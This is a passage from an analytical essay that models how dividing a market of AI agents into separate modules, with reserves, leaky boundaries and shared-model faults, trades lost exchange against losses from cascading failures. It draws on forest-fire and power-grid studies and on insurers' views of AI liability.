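This falls with every module added, so more modules are always better. Each split reduces damage and exchange in the same ratio, so if the first split is worthwhile, so is the next. This happens only because the calculation leaves out reserves. Once each module's reserves are included at a cost of 0.05 per cent, the best number of modules is 13, which gives 3.27 per cent. Models of forest fires had the same problem. *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes* points out that a model in which firebreaks cost almost nothing unrealistically implies that good management could eliminate nearly all fires.

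If damage is proportional, using several model families also doesn't reduce the average loss. Four families have four times as many faults as one, but each fault does a quarter of the damage, so the average loss is still 5 per cent a year. Diversity is then worthwhile only if the operator's dislike of losses grows faster than their size.

The formula for proportional damage also describes a market where damage follows the square but every module brings its own once-in-ten-years failure, so that dividing the market creates more failures. Carreras and colleagues found something similar when they simulated single power grids of up to 1,600 nodes and sets of separate 100-node grids of the same total size. The separate grids had more blackouts, because they couldn't draw on distant power stations when local demand jumped, but the single large grids had many more very large blackouts. The best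 size for a grid rose as lines became more reliable, from 230 nodes when an overloaded line had a 7.5 per cent chance of failing to 1,895 nodes when the chance was 0.9 per cent.

Insurers' worries suggest that damage from AI failures grows faster than in proportion to the size of the failure. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's agent, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once. This is one expert's judgement, and it doesn't show whether damage grows with the square of the failure's size or more slowly.

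### The results together

Each row changes the basic version as described. The last row combines reserves, leaks and the shared-model fault, with quadratic damage.

| Assumptions | Undivided | Ten modules | Best number of modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 10.00% | 1.90% | 10 (1.90%) |
| Reserves | 10.05% | 2.40% | 6 (2.24%) |
| One failure in five crosses every boundary | 10.00% | 3.88% | 8 (3.88%) |
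| Common-cause fault, one model | 15.00% | 6.90% | 10 (6.90%) |
| Common-cause fault, four independent families | 11.25% | 3.15% | 10 (3.15%) |
| Proportional damage | 10.00% | 2.80% | No limit (approaches 2%) |
| Proportional damage and reserves | 10.05% | 3.30% | 13 (3.27%) |
| Reserves, leaks and one shared model | 15.05% | 9.38% | 5 (9.17%) |

In the last row, about three-quarters of the remaining loss at five modules comes from failures that boundaries don't stop. Choosing exactly the right number of modules would reduce the loss by a fraction of a percentage point. Stopping failures from leaking between modules would reduce it by about 2 points, and using four independent model families would reduce it by 3.75.

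### Unequal modules and cautious operators

Real modules would differ in size. Suppose one module holds half the market, nine others share the rest equally, and a failure is equally likely to start at any agent. The basic cost is then 2.71 per cent, higher than the 2.44 per cent for three equal modules. Most of the damage comes from the large module, so splitting it would help far more than splitting any of the others.

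It also makes sense to put the riskiest agents in the smallest modules. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) models a forester who places firebreaks to get the most timber. The best design has small patches where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare. In the simple version in *Re-inventing Willis*, where a fire is eight times as likely, the best patch is a quarter of the size.

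A forester who maximises average timber yield still suffers an occasional enormous fire. Newman and colleagues found that a more cautious design made the largest patches considerably smaller and lowered the average yield only slightly, from 0.904 of the forest to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger caution. They conjectured that smaller patches would also limit the harm from a gap in a firebreak.

A cautious market operator could make a similar trade-off. With reserves, choosing ten modules instead of six costs an extra 0.16 per cent of output a year. In return, a contained failure does damage worth 1 per cent of a year's output instead of 2.8 per cent. If a hidden link joins two modules, the damage is 4 per cent instead of 11 per cent.

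### What an operator could measure

The next table starts from six modules with reserves and shows how far the best number moves when one input changes.

| Input | How an operator could find it | Values tried | Best number of modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange lost if every such deal stops | Run the same work with and without boundaries | 0.5% to 5% of output | 7 to 4 |
| Reserve for each module | Load tests and the price of idle capacity | 0 to 0.1% of output | 10 to 5 |
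| Failures that cross every boundary | Plant faults and run drills, which find only some leaks | None to one in five | 6 to 5 |
| Rate of common-cause faults | Mostly a guess | Any | 6 |
| How damage grows | Mostly a guess | Square or proportional | 6 or 13 |
| Rate of spreading failures | A guess | Once in 100 years to once in 5 | 1 to 8 |

The rate of spreading failures and the damage from losing the whole market matter most, and they matter equally because the formula uses only their product. Changing the rate can change the answer from six modules to no division at all. As with shared flaws, experience helps little in estimating the rate, because even if the true rate were once in ten years, a market would have a 35 per cent chance of going ten years without a spreading failure.

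Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about fleets of agents, where an operator may have seen one fleet-wide event or none. They recommend assuming a range of stressful values and checking how the results change. Insurers have no better figures. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that data on the frequency and severity of AI losses are missing, though all pricing depends on them, and proposes a federal incident database. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* quotes $100 billion in direct losses for a severe AI event, but this is a scenario rather than a forecast.

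The operator can still compare the losses from each wrong choice. If failures come once in a hundred years, six modules lose 1.99 per cent of output a year and an undivided market loses 1.05, so choosing six modules wastes about 0.9 per cent a year. If failures come once in ten years, leaving the market undivided wastes 7.8 per cent a year. Of these two choices, six modules are better if the higher rate has more than about an 11 per cent chance of being the true one. Splitting the market only in two is worthwhile if failures come more often than about once in 70 years.
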